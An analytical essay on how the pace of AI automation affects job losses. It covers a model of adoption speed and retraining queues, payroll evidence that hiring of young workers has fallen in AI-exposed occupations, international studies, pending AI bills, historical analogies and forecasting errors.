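The speed of automation affects both who loses work and for how long. Eduardo Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026) keeps the eventual amount of automation fixed and changes only how quickly it arrives. The model combines an adoption curve, a queue for retraining and workers' decisions about whether to give up on work.

For the adoption curve, let *a* be the share of the eventual automation that employers have already adopted:

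Yearly growth of a = κ × a × (1 − a)

Adoption is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when few employers are left to convert. The number κ sets the pace. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes ln(81)/κ years, which is 14.6 years if κ is 0.30 and 4.4 years if κ is 1. On both paths machines eventually do 35 percent of all work, and a tenth of that change has already happened at the start. The rest displaces people at this rate:

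Share of the workforce displaced per year = 0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

Displaced workers then wait for retraining, job counselling or help with moving. Instructors and places are limited, so the system can move only so many people into new jobs each year. With *Z* for that limit and *U* for the number of people waiting:

People moving into new jobs per year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

In the main scenario Z is 2.625 percent of the workforce. The formula then implies the following waits, for a queue that stays the same length and that nobody abandons:

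| People waiting, as a share of the workforce | Share of the workforce moving into new jobs per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 9.5 months |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1 year |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

Doubling the queue from 5 to 10 percent hardly increases the number of people who get jobs, so almost all of the extra people wait.

A waiting worker occasionally gets a chance to leave the labour force, for example through disability benefits or early retirement, and takes it if it seems better than staying. Staying becomes less attractive when the queue grows or when many retrained workers enter the same jobs and lower the pay there. Under the rule that Levy Yeyati fitted, a small drop in the value of staying can make many more workers leave. If staying is worth 80 percent as much as going straight into a new job at today's wages, fewer than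 1 percent of waiting workers leave each year. At 70 percent, nearly a quarter do.

| | Slower path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10 to 90 percent adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Total displaced, share of workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Displaced per year at the peak, share of workforce | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same people as a share of the workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |

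The same machines end up doing the same work on both paths, but more than three times as many people never return to a job on the faster one. Capacity matters about as much as speed. If the system can handle only half as many people, the share who never return rises from 8.0 to 24.4 percent on the slower path and reaches 45.3 percent on the faster one.

### What the model assumes

The 8 percent is an input. Levy Yeyati chose the exit rule so that the slower path would reproduce a rate taken from a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers. The 26 percent is the model's result, and it depends on these inputs:

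| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work eventually automated | 35% | Assumed |
| Most people the system can place in a year | 2.625% of the workforce | Assumed, equal to peak displacement on the slower path |
| Share of benefit-related exits that turn out to be lasting | 25% | Assumed |
| Speed of retraining without a queue | 1.26 completions per person per year | American training records |
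| Lasting exit on the slower path | 8.0% | Survey of 1,425 displaced workers |
| Response of exit to better prospects | Ten more weeks of unemployment benefit cut monthly exits by 0.5 points | Studies of benefit extensions, 2007–11 |

Nobody has measured how many displaced workers the whole system can move into new jobs each year. In the United States, 2.625 percent of the workforce a year is more than four million people, while the main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. The limit must be far higher than this number because most people find new jobs without a federal course, but it could be well above or below four million.

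Faster adoption also brings the benefits of automation sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is better than the slower one only if automation eventually raises output per worker by at least 7.2 percent, or by 12 percent if free time outside work is given no value. The 7.2 percent threshold falls to 3.8 percent if machines take over 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent, and rises to 9.9 percent if they take over 45 percent. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projects a gain of 4.1 percent in its low case and 9.4 percent in its high case. An employer who automates at the peak also lengthens the queue for everyone else, at a cost of about 1.3 years of average earnings per displaced worker. The employer does not pay that cost, so it has a reason to automate too early.

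Even the slower path is slightly quicker than the spread of the mechanical cotton picker, which was unusually fast. If the automated work consisted of whole occupations, employment in them would fall by about 14 percent a year on the slower path, faster than in handloom weaving's worst decade, and by 39 percent a year on the faster path. Automation is more likely to take some tasks from many jobs, in which case employment in any one occupation would fall more slowly.

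The model's most important gap is that it leaves out people entering the workforce. In the model, all of the lost work comes from people who already have jobs, but English boot firms, German car plants and many American offices adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. If employers do the same with AI, the queue will be shorter than in the model and the harm will fall on people who never joined the queue. The model also leaves out new occupations, which would raise demand for retrained workers.

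### Young workers in the United States

The best evidence so far on who is losing work to AI comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up and divides them into five groups.

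Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

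The decline came from reduced hiring. Layoffs and resignations among young workers fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Pay did not adjust noticeably. Employment fell where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly used it to help them do the tasks themselves.

Economists have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. These figures are for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth:

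| Occupations matched on | Difference in employment growth, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference, and the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. Education is a more serious alternative explanation, because matching on it halves the estimate and leaves it barely distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so matching on education may also remove part of AI's effect. The payroll records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

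The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged for a time during the pandemic. For these reasons, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

### The evidence from other countries

France looks similar. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Contracts also ended less often, and firms that used AI heavily had about as many employees as one would expect from other firms.

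According to an Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo, AI has so far affected jobs mostly through recruitment, and less through job losses among existing workers. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes employment falling among young people in work exposed to AI and rising among older people. It attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

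Canada is the main exception. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), Statistics Canada found that young people may be struggling to get jobs for reasons other than AI. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In a euro-area survey covered by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively expected to add more staff than other firms. Hiring expectations are weaker evidence than payroll data, and the pattern may arise because growing firms are better able to experiment with AI.

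*Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports an estimate that women hold 63 percent of the 4.5 million jobs in France most exposed to AI, though they are just under half of employees. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top the list. Historians have had trouble tracing women bootmakers and telephone operators, but modern records should make it easier to follow these workers.

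### What a null result can rule out

Industry employment totals show no clear effect of AI. Esposito and Zhang examined American workplaces in 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost an extra 1.1 percent of their 2019 employment at existing workplaces, with a standard error of 1.9 points. New workplaces did not create more jobs in exposed industries either. Other researchers they cite find that 10 to 20 percent more firms are being founded in industries where AI is useful to founders, but those firms have not yet visibly raised payroll employment.

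Esposito and Zhang point out that the null result is consistent with AI either having no effect or spreading gradually, since their model predicts only a very small dip in hours in the gradual case. The result does count against a large, sudden shock.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, examined what job losses could have gone undetected in studies that found no effect of generative AI on employment. From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If every saved hour had turned into lost employment, each 1 percent of working time spent with AI would have cut employment by roughly 0.36 percent. Meng and Chen re-estimated a well-known null result and found it compatible with a cut of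 up to about 0.39 percent, so the study could not have excluded even this worst case.

Even that worst case would be only about 2 percent of jobs. So it is reasonable to conclude that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026, though it may have displaced some workers. The calculation assumes that hours of AI use follow each occupation's exposure, which nobody has checked closely, and leaves out AI systems that run without a person operating them.

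### Fewer hires, few layoffs

The American, French and Irish evidence resembles the decline of English bootmaking, which shrank because too few new workers entered the trade. Existing workers mostly stay, while young people go into other work.

One large difference is that the number of artisan bootmakers was falling, while employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI has kept growing. Employers in these occupations have so far hired fewer beginners despite that growth. They may expect to need fewer people later, or they may want experienced staff who can check what AI produces.

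A hiring slump would produce much the same pattern. Since 2022 American employers have hired and dismissed fewer people of every age, and a shortage of openings hurts newcomers most. Meng and Chen note that young workers in exposed occupations saw similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. A purely cyclical explanation is less likely because the gap has widened steadily since late 2022 without a recession, and because the results differ between where AI is used to replace work and where it is used to assist. But a forecaster should allow a substantial chance that some of the gap will close when hiring recovers.

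Payroll data do not show what happened to the young people who would have held the jobs that disappeared. Growth in less exposed occupations offset about two-thirds of the loss in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. Some of them must therefore have found other work, as young women did after the telephone cutovers. It is not yet known whether a 23-year-old who would have become a programmer instead becomes a nurse or a barista, or what that person earns at 30. Researchers could begin to find out in the early 2030s by linking tax records.

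### Politics ahead of the job losses

The public already worries about AI, though large job losses have not occurred. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, cites one poll in which 66 percent of American voters feared AI and another in which 40 percent of Americans feared losing their jobs to technology, up from 28 percent two years earlier. In France, DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that 62 percent think AI puts jobs at risk. Because the polls asked different questions, only the American rise from 28 to 40 percent shows a change over time.

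By Wooldridge's account, local opponents blocked or stalled 48 American data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, objecting to water and electricity use as well as to AI. Politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Josh Hawley, on the right, make similar calls for regulation.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by early December:

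- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up a federal regulator but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models do to others.

All three would let the government block dangerous models. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) quotes President Trump telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", so none of these is likely to become law soon.

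AI companies themselves have asked for a slower pace. In July more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, but he opposes a general pause.

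David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors. There are precedents for this reading and for a more charitable one. Bolton's cotton manufacturers had reason to want a minimum wage in 1808, because without one their competitors could undercut them, and an AI company that slows down alone faces the same problem. But Edison's warnings about alternating current, though partly justified, also served his business.

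The record contains early political reactions as well as late ones:

| Technology | Starting point | Reaction | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Edison sells power, 1882 | New York orders companies to bury their wires, 1884 | 2 |
| Power loom | Horrocks's patent, 1802 | Riots in Lancashire, 1812 and 1826 | 10 and 24 |
| Threshing machine | Meikle's invention, 1786 | Captain Swing riots, 1830 | 44 |
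| Industrial robots | General Motors installs one, 1961 | Votes in areas with many robots, 2016 | 55 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | Bills in Congress, 2026 | 4 |

The quick reaction to electricity was about physical danger, while the slower ones were mostly about work. The 2026 bills look more like the order to bury the wires, since the provisions Transformer describes address dangerous models and don't help people who lose their jobs. If AI follows the older pattern, the fight over jobs will come later, probably during a recession.

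Congress acted early for workers once, with the retraining law of 1962, but it had cut back the help by the time computers displaced large numbers of clerks. Forecasters should therefore predict when a law will pass separately from when displaced people will receive money.

Wooldridge, who expects rebellions on a scale never seen before, goes too far in writing that powerful backlashes have always followed economic revolutions. More hand spinners than Luddites lost their jobs, yet the spinners had far less effect on politics, and the telephone operators had almost no effect on policy. People with little bargaining power, or whose jobs disappear because employers stop hiring, may never organize. Young graduates could respond differently, since they are often politically active and live in cities.

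### Whether the past is a guide

The strongest argument for using the historical record is that technologies spread only as fast as institutions adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products that use them and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because firms must redesign their work and courts, hospitals and regulators move cautiously. Electric motors are one of their examples of slow adoption. They also predict new work for people, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI.

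Surveys of AI use partly support stage models. Esposito and Zhang report that 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for work by the second quarter of 2026, seven years after the first usable language models. Computers took 16 years from the first mass-market PCs to reach that level, though the internet took only about six. By October 2026, only 24 percent of American employers used AI in any part of their business. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used AI, but just 31 percent of those firms had seen productivity gains.

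Hours of use are a better measure of adoption than the number of users. If Meng and Chen's range reflects a steady rise from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of working hours, use grew by around 30 percent a year. That is close to the early growth on Levy Yeyati's slower path. On the faster path, adoption more than doubles in the first year. The comparison is rough because using AI for an hour does not automate an hour of work. The figures also stop in mid-2026, so they don't reflect stronger models released since, some of which work unattended for long periods.

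Slow adoption would not help much if AI could also do the new work. Daniel Susskind, an economist, argues in *A World Without Work* (2020) that economists have wrongly assumed that people will be best placed to do whatever tasks growth creates. Suppose automation removes 100 jobs, while lower prices and new products create enough work to employ 120 people. People would need to do about 83 percent of the new work to replace the lost jobs. If they do 90 percent, they get 108 jobs, but if machines do half, they get only 60. In every past transition, people did nearly all the new tasks that required judgement or conversation because no machine could, so there is no historical evidence of what happens when their share is lower.

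The standard reply is that comparative advantage would keep people employed as long as computing capacity is scarce and has more valuable uses than doing their work. But it wouldn't stop wages from falling to the cost of running a machine, which may not be enough to support a family. The new job titles that appear over the next ten years will be useful evidence, especially if researchers record how much of the work AI does in each.

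Some people fear that AI could cause a harm from which societies cannot recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that societies cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that kills everyone, the way they learned from electrical fires, because nobody would be left to adapt. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

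That number is one person's judgement and cannot come from a count of past cases, because any society able to study its past transitions has survived them. The historical record therefore provides neither reassurance about extinction nor an estimate of its probability. A forecaster has to judge this risk from what AI systems can do and how well people control them, and keep it separate from employment forecasts, which all assume that humanity survives.

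### Which way forecasters have erred

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, underestimated it most. AI specialists came closer but also expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

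These results cover one short period, and the errors are linked, because a forecaster who underestimates the models will tend to underestimate the revenue too. The results are good evidence that forecasters were slow to extrapolate progress in AI itself, but much weaker evidence about jobs, where a famous forecast overestimated the change. In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution correctly predicted that computers would become very powerful, but wrongly predicted that private employers would create almost no new jobs.

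A forecaster can allow for both errors by raising the odds of fast adoption without assuming how badly workers would fare. Suppose someone gave the slower of Levy Yeyati's paths an 80 percent chance and the faster one 20 percent. The expected share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good would be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 26, or 11.6 percent. After reading Todd, the forecaster might move to even odds, which gives 17 percent. With half the assumed capacity to help people into new jobs, the same even odds give about 35 percent. Halving that capacity thus changes the forecast more than the shift in odds does, and governments could measure and increase the capacity before they know how fast AI will spread.
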